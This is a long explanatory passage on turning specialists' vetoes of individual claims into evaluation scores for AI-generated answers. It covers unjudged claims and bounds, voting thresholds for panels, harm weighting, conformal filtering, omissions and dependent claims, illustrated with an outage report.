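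Specialists have to work together to judge a claim that spans their fields. The payments engineer knows how fast the program resent requests, and the network engineer knows how much the link could carry, so they can settle the claim by comparing the two numbers. Claim 4 is harder because the panel has to weigh a chain of events, and an argument can be wrong even if nobody can find the flaw. People on a panel may also defer to whoever seems closest to the subject, as second annotators did in the DeepFact pilot. If each engineer writes down an opinion before the meeting, the evaluator can at least see who changed their mind.

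When specialists disagree, the evaluator first has to find out whether the disagreement is real. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates three sources of labelling error: items that mislead everybody, lasting differences between people, and one person's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. Asking the same specialists again a week later would reveal the third. Removing opinions from the list of claims doesn't remove most disagreements. For *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, two AI models labelled 800 claims and disagreed on 41% of the factual ones and 38% of the subjective ones.

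Discussion resolves many disputes but not all. Huang and colleagues showed experts 17 disputed labels on scientific claims, with the reasons for each side but not their source. The experts weren't confident enough to settle seven of them. Another disputed claim was that attention-deficit medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Earlier research found no increase in such events, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease more broadly, so two careful cardiologists could disagree about the claim.

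When there isn't enough time or money to check every claim, someone has to choose which ones to check. Annotators in the DeepFact pilot sometimes needed hours for a single claim, and one report could contain hundreds of claims. FactReview ranks its planned experiments by the importance of the claim. It retrains a model, the most expensive kind of check, only when the claim is central to a paper and the budget allows it. For the company, a replay that tests claim 5 is probably worth more than a search through years of logs for similar outages.

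With enough effort, specialists can usually judge claims that are ambiguous, span several fields or take a lot of work to check. No specialist can judge opinions, claims whose evidence no longer exists, or disputes that the available research can't settle.

The number of claims left unjudged also depends on how willing the judge is to guess. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 85 claims about long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei. The claims were unusually hard because the researchers had already removed those that a language model could answer from memory. Without access to the literature, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to judge 95% of the claims, while Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 7% and judged only about a third of the rest correctly. The researchers' own system, which searches the literature,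 declined 36% and judged about four in five of the rest correctly. A short list of unjudged claims may therefore mean that the judges were well informed, or that they guessed.

### Four ways to count unjudged claims

Suppose the longer report contains 20 claims. Specialists veto 3, let 11 stand and can't judge the other 6. If they had somehow judged all 20, some share r of those 6 would have survived, and the share of the whole report that survived would be

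11/20 + (6/20) × r = 0.55 + 0.30r.

An evaluator has four options, and three of them amount to choosing a value for r.

| Treatment | Assumed r | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Count unjudged claims as vetoed | 0 | 11/20 = 55% |
| Drop them | 11/14, the rate among judged claims | 11/14 = 79% |
| Count them as standing | 1 | 17/20 = 85% |
| Report them separately | None | 11 standing, 3 vetoed, 6 unjudged; 55% to 85% |

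The range in the last row gives worst-case bounds. The specialists' answers are compatible with any r between 0 and 1, and so with any result between 55% and 85%. The result is therefore partially identified, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines as having more than one value compatible with the observed data. The bounds cover only the share of claims that would survive review. The share that are true could be even lower, because specialists miss some errors.

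*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, credits bounds of this kind for incomplete data to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed them in 1989. They are appealing because they rest on the observed data alone, so a mistaken assumption about the missing part can't make them wrong. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that their width equals the share of missing outcomes, which here is 6/20, or 30 percentage points. A larger evaluation doesn't narrow the range, which would still run from 55% to 85% with 2,000 claims in the same proportions. Only further judgments narrow it, by 5 points each in the 20-claim report.

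The bounds should exclude opinions, because no amount of effort could settle them. If two of the six unjudged claims are opinions, 18 claims remain and the bounds become 11/18 (61%) and 15/18 (83%).

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* reports 929 supported claims, 250 refuted ones and 559 for which annotators found too little evidence, after excluding 175 that were opinions or otherwise impossible to evaluate. The support rate is 79% if the 559 are dropped, 53% if they are all counted as refuted, and 86% if they are all counted as supported. The researchers use only the judged claims when they conclude that roughly one in five verifiable claims is incorrect, but the figure would be nearly one in two if all 559 were false.

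Missing documents explain little of the gap, because annotators had pages to read for all but two of the 1,913 claims. But they could use only pages from approved sites, so a wider search might have settled some of the 559 claims.

### When dropping is safe

Dropping the unjudged claims gives the right answer only if they would survive at the same rate as the judged ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It turns a range of possible answers into a single number, but according to the 2020 survey, nobody can refute it from the data, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed.

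The claims that no specialist can judge may be false more often than the ones they can. Claim 4 is correct only if several earlier steps are, so it has more ways to be wrong than claim 1. A false claim may also be hard to recognise as false. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, which annotators might label "unverifiable" because they can't rule out that such a study exists. If many unjudged claims are like this, dropping them makes the system look more accurate than it is.

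In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined four AI graders of short factual answers and found that 79% to 89% of the answers they marked "cannot judge" were correct. Counting those answers as wrong would have been a serious mistake. Dropping them might have done little harm, because people judged a similar share of answers, 82%, correct in the pilot study that supplied some of the material. But these were short answers to trivia-style questions, and the results could be quite different for unjudged claims in a specialist report.

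Dropping unjudged claims also hides how much of an answer nobody has checked. Suppose a second system's report has 20 claims, of which 15 stand, 4 are vetoed and 1 is unjudged. Dropping the unjudged claim gives 15/19, or 79%, the same score as the first report. But the second report's bounds are 75% and 80%, so its score is much more certain. Dropping can also raise the score of a vague report. If one of the first report's three vetoed claims had been too unclear to judge, its score would have been 11/13, or 85%. Training a system on this score could therefore reward vagueness.

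### Narrowing the range

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran applied the idea to surveys with missing answers in 1953 but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, abandoned it because the results were so conservative. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a compromise that limits how far the missing outcomes are assumed to differ from the observed ones. In the 20-claim report, 79% of the judged claims stand. An evaluator might assume that the unjudged claims would do no better than that and at most 30 points worse, which puts r between 0.49 and 0.79 and the overall result between 70% and 79%. This range is only as reliable as the 30-point limit, which needs justification, such as results from earlier reports.

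The safest way to get such a reason is to judge a random sample of the unjudged claims much more thoroughly. In an evaluation with 2,000 claims and 600 unjudged, the organisers could send 60 of the 600 to joint panels and longer investigations. If 30 of the 60 survived, r would be about 0.5 and the overall result about 70%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This works only if the extra effort settles nearly all of the 60, so it is better suited to claims that cross fields or take a lot of work to judge than to claims without evidence.

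AI judgments might also help tighten the bounds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) presents a method that does this using a language model's guesses about the missing outcomes, without requiring the guesses to be very accurate. In a partly simulated experiment with customer-service data, the guesses narrowed the bounds by about 89% on average. The method treats the guess as a "shadow variable", which broadly means that once the true outcome is known, the guess must give no further information about whether that outcome is missing. This assumption is doubtful for claims, because when a false claim is too vague for specialists to judge, the AI is also more likely to judge it true.

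Some comparisons may hold even when the overall rate is uncertain. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audits 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool with two automatic checkers. Both checkers flagged the same 8.7% of claims as unsupported, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The audit concludes that these measurements can't identify the true rate. The two figures aren't strict bounds either, because both checkers could be wrong about the same claim. But both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance, so that finding is more trustworthy than either overall figure.

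### Labels for claims that nobody can settle

Many benchmarks record uncertainty and then discard it. Huang and colleagues gave a sentence with several parts the label of its worst part, then merged inconclusive sentences with contradicted ones as "unsupported". Of the test sentences they had not altered, 27% were unsupported, but this figure doesn't show how many were contradicted and how many were inconclusive. In the 20-claim report, the same merger would count 3 vetoed claims and 6 unjudged claims as 9 failures.

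In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) go further. They label each claim "supported", "irrelevant", "unverifiable" or "non-factual", and every label except "supported" counts against it. They use these labels to set a threshold for a filter that removes doubtful claims from AI answers. At the strictest setting, 96% to 97% of filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and up to nine in ten answers lost every claim. Answers left empty still counted as fully supported. The strict labels are probably not the only cause of these losses, because the filter ranks claims by a simple measure of text similarity.

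Other schemes separate the reasons a claim can't be judged. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of AI systems that flatter their users, sorts users' claims into seven categories. A claim is "invalid" if evidence refutes it, "unsupported" if there is no evidence for or against it, and "contested" if there is evidence on both sides and experts disagree. The other four categories are for valid, partially valid, value-based and unverifiable claims. The scheme roughly covers opinions, missing evidence and disagreement among specialists. It doesn't cover claims that span two fields or cost too much to check, problems that depend more on the review than on the claim.

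FactReview labels claims as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. A claim is questioned if the authors could plausibly answer the objection, or if the evidence for and against it is equally strong. In the second case, the reviewer sees both sides. For an unverified claim, the report lists the missing material, such as code or data. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar principle when an AI judge compares research reports. If the program can't retrieve a source, the judge uses the material available and doesn't treat the missing source as support.

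A label for unsettled claims can also be used for poorly supported verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes an AI judge that can answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". A program checks the answer against fixed rules. For example, a verdict of "supported" needs evidence for everything the claim asserts, and passages that disagree require "conflicting evidence". If a verdict breaks a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information". An evaluator could do the same with specialists' verdicts, moving a standing claim to the unjudged list when the engineer's note mentions no log or setting.

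Some graders flag cases for human review. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour by AI agents, collects three automatic judgments on each case. If fewer than two agree on yes or no, the result is "uncertain". The grader also flags a case if the judgments aren't unanimous or their average confidence is below 0.8. A flag means only that someone should review the case, so it would be a mistake to count flagged cases as reviewed.

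### The case for and against strictness

Ai and colleagues label a claim "refute" if the literature contradicts it or if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. They defend this strict rule by arguing that whoever makes a claim has the burden of proving it. They explain that the label means there is no good reason to accept the claim, not that it is false. A separate label, "uncertain", is for relevant evidence that is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting.

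This strictness suits people who have to act on an answer. If the company installs a 10-second limit because nobody could object to claim 5, it may break something that depends on longer locks. It also removes the incentive to write vague claims, since a claim that nobody can judge scores no better than one that specialists veto.

The main objection is that evidence is often missing because the search was poor. Ai and colleagues tested this on 406 claims about interactions between proteins. When given one abstract chosen by experts for each claim, a language model matched the experts' verdict 60% of the time. When given five abstracts from an ordinary search, it matched them 52% of the time, and it refuted too many claims because it found no clear support for them. Their own system, which keeps searching until it has enough evidence, matched the experts on about 78% of the claims.

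Older fact-checkers also fail to recognise many supported sentences. On the DeepFact test set, VeriScore recognised only 37% of them and SAFE 41%. Huang and colleagues note that such programs often default to "unsupported" when a search fails.

Even a perfect search would find nothing about a new discovery. Ai and colleagues took some of their supported claims from interactions that a database added in 2025, each with at least two publications behind it. Before the first of those publications appeared, their rule would have labelled these true claims "refute". A system that proposed a correct but untested explanation would get the same score as one that made something up, and training on that score would teach systems to repeat what others had already established. This is a serious drawback in the difficult, specialised work that elimination labels are meant for.

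The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to rely on a claim can reasonably demand support for it, while someone measuring how often a system is wrong needs to know which claims are false. Separate labels serve both purposes because they can be merged later, and merging can't be undone. The company could refuse to install the 10-second limit until someone has tested it, and still not record claim 5 as an error.

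## Turning vetoes into a verdict on one answer

After the engineers judge the claims in the outage report, the company still has to decide what to do with the report as a whole. Suppose the database engineer vetoes claim 1 because the lock lasted only 20 seconds, and the other two engineers let claims 2 and 3 stand. The report could count as a failure or as mostly right, depending on the rule that turns judgments into a verdict. In the table, N is the number of claims specialists judged and V is the number they vetoed, so here N = 3 and V = 1. The evaluator reports the unjudged claims, 4 and 5, separately.

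| Rule | Definition | Question it answers | Outage report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any veto | Reject the answer if V ≥ 1 | Is every claim right? | Reject |
| Share standing | (N − V)/N | How much of the answer is right? | 67% |
| Harm-weighted share | Weight of the standing claims divided by the weight of all N claims | How much of what could do harm is right? | 40%, if claim 1 has a weight of 3 and the others 1 |
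| Limit on vetoes | Reject the answer if V > m | Are there more errors than the reader can tolerate? | Accept, if m = 1 |
| Removal | Delete the vetoed claims and release the rest | Which parts can people use? | Release claims 2 and 3 |

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a program that compares AI answers with source documents and applies the any-veto rule, flagging the whole answer if any claim is unfaithful. True claims therefore can't mask a false one, as they can when an answer is scored by the share of its claims that stand. Under that score, a 40-claim answer with one dangerous error can still get 97.5%. But the any-veto rule treats a wrong date as severely as a dangerous error.

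The calculations below assume that claims are independent, so whether one claim is true or vetoed doesn't affect the others. Claims in an explanation often depend on one another, which changes some of the results.

### How length affects the verdict

If each of 40 claims is 99% likely to be true, the whole answer has a 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, chance of being right. A specialist who never made a mistake would therefore reject a third of such answers under the any-veto rule. Real specialists also veto some true claims. With a false-veto rate of f, a flawless answer of N claims gets no vetoes with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

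| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are true, at 99% each | Flawless answers rejected, at f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 10% |
| 10 | 90% | 18% |
| 20 | 82% | 33% |
| 40 | 67% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 87% |

A system can therefore pass more often by writing less, and a report can fail more often if the splitter divides it into more claims.

Allowing a limited number of vetoes per answer accounts for specialists' mistakes. In a flawless 40-claim answer, a false-veto rate of 2% produces 0.8 vetoes on average. If the evaluator tolerates two vetoes, only 5% of these flawless answers fail. With a catch rate of 0.60, the same limit rejects 81% of 40-claim answers with five false claims, but only 13% of those with one. A limit of two therefore suits readers who can tolerate an isolated error. The limit must rise with the number of claims, because a limit of two would reject 32% of flawless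 100-claim answers.

Deleting vetoed claims looks better than rejecting the whole answer when claims are independent. Suppose a system's claims are true 99% of the time, and the specialists have s = 0.60 and f = 0.02. The any-veto rule accepts only 35% of the system's 40-claim answers. Of the accepted answers, 85% are entirely true, but so are more than half of the rejected ones. If the evaluator deletes only the vetoed claims, every answer is released with about 39 of its 40 claims, and 85% of the released answers are still entirely true. A veto on one independent claim is no evidence about the other 39, so discarding them gains nothing. Rejecting the whole answer makes more sense if errors cluster, as they seemed to in the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested.

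### Asking three specialists about each claim

Asking several specialists about each claim can reduce false vetoes, but not if one veto is enough to count against a claim. Suppose three independent specialists, each with s = 0.60 and f = 0.02, examine every claim under this any-veto rule. A false claim survives only when all three miss it, so the panel catches 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of false claims. But a flawless 40-claim answer must pass 120 judgments, and the rule rejects 1 − 0.98¹²⁰ = 91% of such answers.

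If a claim fails only when at least two of the three specialists veto it, the panel catches 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65% of false claims. It rejects only about 5% of flawless answers, because two specialists seldom veto the same true claim by mistake. The last two columns of the table again assume that 99% of the system's claims are true.

| Vetoes needed against a claim | False claims caught | Flawless 40-claim answers rejected | All answers accepted | Accepted answers that are entirely true |
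|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 60% | 55% | 35% | 85% |
| 1 of 3 | 94% | 91% | 6% | 97% |
| 2 of 3 | 65% | 5% | 74% | 87% |
| 3 of 3 | 22% | 0.03% | 92% | 73% |

Requiring two vetoes out of three is better in every column than relying on one specialist. Whether it is better than accepting a single veto from the panel depends on how much the evaluator minds losing good answers. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for three AI judges recognising claims with conflicting evidence. When one judge's vote was enough to mark a claim as conflicting, the panel recognised 89% of these claims, compared with 77% under a majority vote, but its accuracy on claims with a clear answer was 67% instead of 78%.

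*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* tested such thresholds on radiologists. The researchers drew random groups of up to 15, chose a threshold on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half, repeating this 2,500 times. Their general-purpose threshold was halfway between the radiologists' average true-positive and false-positive rates. Tuning it to a particular goal, such as fewer false alarms, improved the results further. With s = 0.60 and f = 0.02, the halfway point is 31% of the panel, so a veto from one specialist in three would be enough. That threshold is reasonable for a single claim, but it works badly for a verdict on 40 claims at once, as the table shows.

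### Shared errors and scarce expertise

These figures assume that specialists make independent mistakes. Three payments engineers who rely on the same outdated manual will share some mistakes. Suppose that 1% of true claims contradict the manual, so all three engineers veto them, and that independent mistakes account for the rest of each engineer's 2% false-veto rate. The two-veto rule then rejects 34% of flawless 40-claim answers instead of 5%.

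Shared blind spots also reduce the benefit of a panel. If a quarter of false claims look right to every specialist, and each specialist catches 80% of the others, each still catches 60% overall. But the one-veto rule catches only 74% of false claims, instead of the 94% it would catch if the specialists' misses were independent.

Radiologists seem to have such blind spots. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a single radiologist found 63.9% of cancers on average, and two who discussed their disagreements found 68.6%. If their misses had been independent, two readers would have found about 87%. The discussions explain little of the gap, because the study mentions only one cancer that one reader flagged and the pair then dismissed. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible on the images, and more readers would not have found those.

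AI judges can share even more of their mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model for several verdicts and took a majority vote. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models on an adversarial test, and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Predictions of the panels' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation. Panels of different models were also less accurate than independent votes would have been. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and concludes that no weighting of the votes can make up the difference.

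Finding three specialists may also be impossible. Elimination labels are meant for narrow fields, and the company may employ only one payments engineer. Suppose the other two reviewers are engineers from neighbouring fields who each catch 20% of false claims about payments. The two-veto rule then catches 23% of those claims, while the payments engineer alone would catch 60%.

When three real specialists are available, the evaluator can save time by asking one to read every claim and the other two to check only the vetoed ones. A 40-claim answer would need about 42 judgments instead of 120. If a veto counts only when at least one of the other two agrees, the panel catches 50% of false claims and rejects about 3% of flawless answers. The catch rate is lower than with one specialist because nobody else reviews the claims that the first specialist did not veto.

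### Fourteen AI judges and a minority veto

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested veto thresholds on a larger panel of 14 AI models. Because the judges weren't specialists, the catch rates are weak evidence of what experts would achieve. Each model wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and all 14 models then judged every item of feedback. Human experts labelled the nearly 6,000 items from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

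Most of the judges accepted over 96% of valid items but vetoed less than 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most critical, vetoing 53.5% of invalid items, but it also vetoed 16.2% of valid ones.

Jain and colleagues compared voting rules by how closely they estimated the share of valid feedback from each of the six models. The worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, and the worst by a majority vote was off by 14.8. Part of the problem was that 9.7% of the judgments were unusable, often because the judge had not copied the feedback or its line number correctly. After the researchers repaired most of these, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points. The largest error was 2.8 points under a rule that counted an item as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges vetoed it. The repairs made little difference to this rule's estimates, because it doesn't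 count a missing judgment as a veto.

The four-veto rule caught 30.9% of invalid items, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid ones. A lower threshold could have caught at most 74% of the invalid items, because the other 26% got past all 14 judges. The judges also tended to notice the same errors. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority would have rejected only about 5% of the invalid items instead of 19.2%.

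The best threshold may differ for another panel, and Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find this one. The rule would also be unsafe for judging whole answers. With a false-veto rate of 4.5% per item, the any-veto rule would reject 84% of flawless 40-item answers.

Their most accurate method corrects for the judges' leniency instead of counting votes. As with standing claims, if a share p of a system's items are valid, a judge should accept a share p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s) of them. A judge that rejects 25% of invalid items (s = 0.25) and 4% of valid ones (f = 0.04) would accept 94% of the items from a system that is right 90% of the time. With 14 systems and 14 judges, there are 196 such shares and 42 unknowns, namely an accuracy for each system and two rates for each judge. A regression fits these unknowns to the observed shares while staying close to the human labels.

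Without human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points, since lenient judges and accurate systems produce similar shares. With labels for one system, it matched the best voting rule. With labels for five systems, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's catch rate and false-veto rate are the same for every system. It estimates only how often a system is right overall, so the company can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular outage report.

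### Weighting claims by harm

Counting vetoes gives a wrong date the same importance as a wrong drug dose. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, weight claims by risk when they evaluate AI answers to veterinary questions. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks whether the passages cited in the answer support them. It also rates how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). This rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is in fact wrong. The score is

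1 − Σ wᵏ(1 − v) / Σ wᵏ,

where w is the harm rating, v is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, and k is 2.426. Kartáč and colleagues chose this exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, the claims rated 5 would carry half of the total weight. A claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1.

Suppose an outage report has nine background details rated 1 and one claim rated 5, that the company can safely delete the resent payment requests. If a specialist vetoes any one claim, the report's unweighted score is 90%. The weighted score is 98% if the vetoed claim is a background detail and 15% if it is the claim about deleting requests.

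The researchers tested the method on 4,986 claims from six models' answers to 67 questions. Three veterinary experts, including at least one practising vet, judged each claim. They agreed only moderately about harm (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and more about whether the sources supported a claim (0.62). The best AI judges' ratings correlated with the experts' combined ratings at up to 0.76 for harm and 0.78 for support. When the researchers removed the detailed definitions of the five rating levels, the correlation for one AI judge's harm ratings fell from 0.73 to 0.66.

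It is less clear that the weights improve the final score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the weighted score for a passage had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' weighted score, and 0.77 without the AI's harm ratings. The ratings did help predict the total unsupported harm in a passage, Σ wᵏ(1 − v), raising the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74. This total has another advantage for vetoes, because a system can't improve it by adding harmless true claims, which can slightly improve the weighted score.

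A company could replace the automatic check with engineers' vetoes and keep the weights. Someone would still have to choose the ratings before seeing the vetoes, because a person who already knows which claims failed could choose ratings that produce either verdict.

### Removing claims until the rest are reliable

Removal by veto needs specialists to read every answer. Conformal filtering needs their judgments on only a limited set of answers, and uses these to decide which claims to remove from later ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

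1. A program gives each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often the claim recurs when the system answers the same question again.
2. For each of n answers whose claims people have already judged, the evaluator finds the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims and continues to do so if it is raised further.
3. The evaluator sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the evaluator will accept.
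4. For each new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores below that cutoff and joins the rest into a text.

With 50 judged answers and an accepted error rate of 10%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the evaluator picks the 46th cutoff. If the new answer resembles the judged ones, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to rank in any of the 51 positions. The chosen cutoff is therefore high enough with probability at least 46/51, or about 90%, so at least 90% of released texts should contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version that guarantees only that a certain share of the remaining claims is true, but they found that it gained little.

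They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Without filtering, only about a quarter of the biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by around 15 percentage points.

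The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The new answers resemble the judged ones.** Formally, the two sets must be exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. A change of system or subject can break this assumption.
- **The judgments are correct.** If specialists miss 40% of false claims, the method can promise only that they would find nothing to veto in 90% of released texts.
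- **Joining the claims changes nothing.** The final text must say exactly what the remaining claims say.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee holds only on average across all answers. A filter could meet a 90% target overall while doing much worse on network questions than on database questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) extends the guarantee to each of several groups, which an evaluator could define by field.

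Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the new answers differ from the judged ones. When they set the cutoff using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, reliability could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the judged answers brought reliability back to the target, but it also made the cutoff stricter, which left many more answers empty.

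Empty answers also inflate the success rate, because they count as free of false claims. In the tests by Rehman and Yeh, 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on one dataset met the standard at the 95% target, but only 72% of the non-empty ones did. At the 80% target, 70% of the non-empty answers had met it, so the stricter filter mostly produced more empty answers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are not empty, and whether those contain enough to answer the question.

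### Missing statements

Suppose the resent requests charged some customers twice and the outage report doesn't mention it. All five claims could still be true, and the report would pass every rule in this section. Specialists can't veto the missing warning because they can only veto claims the report makes.

Missing statements can be the most serious errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 medical cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, up to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. However, the automatic grader often counted advice as missing if the answer only implied it.

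Omissions are not the most common error in every task. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), AI models omitted 33.4% of the required decisions during patients' initial work-up and got only 0.3% wrong. When determining the stage of a cancer, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong, so specialists would have had much more to veto in that task.

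An evaluator can let specialists veto omissions by adding a claim for each piece of information the answer must include. Before reading the report, the payments engineer might require it to state whether customers were charged twice. The evaluator then adds the claim "The report states whether customers were charged twice", which the engineer can veto if it is false. The claim can have its own harm weight, and vetoing it can count towards a limit on vetoes.

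Removing a vetoed claim can create an omission. If the report says that 40 customers paid twice and the real number is 400, removing that claim also removes the only warning that customers paid twice. After removing claims, the evaluator should therefore compare the remaining text with the required statements and ask for a correction if a warning has disappeared.

Some evidence suggests that listing requirements helps AI judges. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared AI judges' scores for flawed medical notes with their scores for intact copies. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing (chance is 50%). Rewording the instructions or letting several judges vote didn't solve the problem.

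Listing the facts from the doctor's conversation with the patient, then checking the note for each one, helped find omissions. One version found 24.6% of the omissions with false alarms on 2.7% of notes, and another found 36.9% with false alarms on 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions. Human reviewers may need less help, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors.

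Specialists don't always agree about what an answer should include. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two physicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had found in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Of these, 141 seemed clinically meaningful to at least one physician, but only 71 did to both. An evaluator could require a statement only if two specialists ask for it, which would keep the list of requirements short but lose some warnings that one of them rightly wanted.

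The medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues shows how to build such a list on a larger scale. Eight AI models suggested appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case, and the researchers merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. An answer should include actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less. The ratings also determine how severe an error is, and an error counted as severe only if the physicians' rating was unanimous.

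Copying the requirements from an expert's own answer is less reliable. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with the conversations the notes documented and found significant discrepancies in every note, most commonly missing facts.

In both medical studies, the list of requirements came from a good source, either a recorded conversation or physicians who knew how to handle the case. Elimination labels are meant for questions where nobody may know everything a good answer should contain. A partial list is still possible, because the payments engineer can require a statement about double charges without knowing what caused the outage. Each specialist can contribute requirements from one field, but the list will miss any warning that none of them thought of.

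## Claims that depend on one another

When the database engineer vetoes claim 1 because the lock lasted only 20 seconds, claim 4 also loses its support. The supposed 60-second lock was the outage report's evidence that the outage began in the database. But claim 4 could still be true, because something else in the database, such as a failing disk, may have started the outage.

Suppose claim 4 is 95% likely if claims 1 to 3 are all true, and 30% of outages without a long lock begin in the database. The veto then lowers the probability of claim 4 to 30%, not to zero, so it would be wrong either to count claim 4 as a second error or to leave it unchanged. If the evaluator deleted only claim 1, the report would still conclude "so the outage began in the database", but an essential step would be missing.

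### Keeping a claim only with its support

A dependency graph has an arrow from each claim to every claim that directly relies on it. In the outage report, arrows run from claims 1 and 2 to claim 3, and from claim 3 to claim 4. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims, so claim 4's ancestors are claims 1, 2 and 3.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, use these graphs to improve conformal filtering, which deletes claims whose scores fall on the wrong side of a cutoff. Their standard, coherent factuality, requires each claim in an ordered list to be deducible from the claims before it, together with the question and accepted background knowledge. A true claim fails this standard if the steps leading to it are missing. In one example, a problem about points on a line, the older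 filter deleted a step that calculated a slope but kept the next step, which set that slope equal to another.

Their filter first drops every claim whose risk score is above the cutoff, then drops any remaining claim whose ancestor was dropped. Suppose the four claims have risk scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, and the cutoff is 0.5. The older filter would delete only claim 2, while the new one would also delete claims 3 and 4, which rely on it, leaving only claim 1. To set the cutoff, the evaluator takes each answer that people have already judged and finds how far the cutoff can rise before the filtered answer contains an error or an unsupported step. The rest of the calculation is the same as in ordinary conformal filtering.

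A language model, GPT-4o, draws the graphs. The graphs only have to give each claim enough ancestors to support it, so they may contain unnecessary arrows. A missing arrow can leave a claim without support, and an extra one can cause a good claim to be deleted. For instance, the network engineer may have seen the resent requests in the traffic records, in which case claim 3 has its own evidence and should survive a veto on claim 1. An evaluator could check this by asking each engineer whether they relied on any other claim.

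The graphs also represent alternative support poorly. If claim 4 followed from either the lock or an early database alarm, only one of them would be needed. Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that an ordinary graph has no unique way to represent this. A graph with arrows from both to claim 4 would delete the claim after a veto on the lock, even though the alarm still supported it.

Deleting unsupported claims helps readers who want to know what to rely on, but it inflates the error count. If the engineers veto claim 2, claims 3 and 4 are deleted with it, leaving one claim out of four and a score of 25%, although the engineers found only one mistake. The evaluator should count that veto once and list claims 3 and 4 separately as unsupported.

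### How well the graphs work

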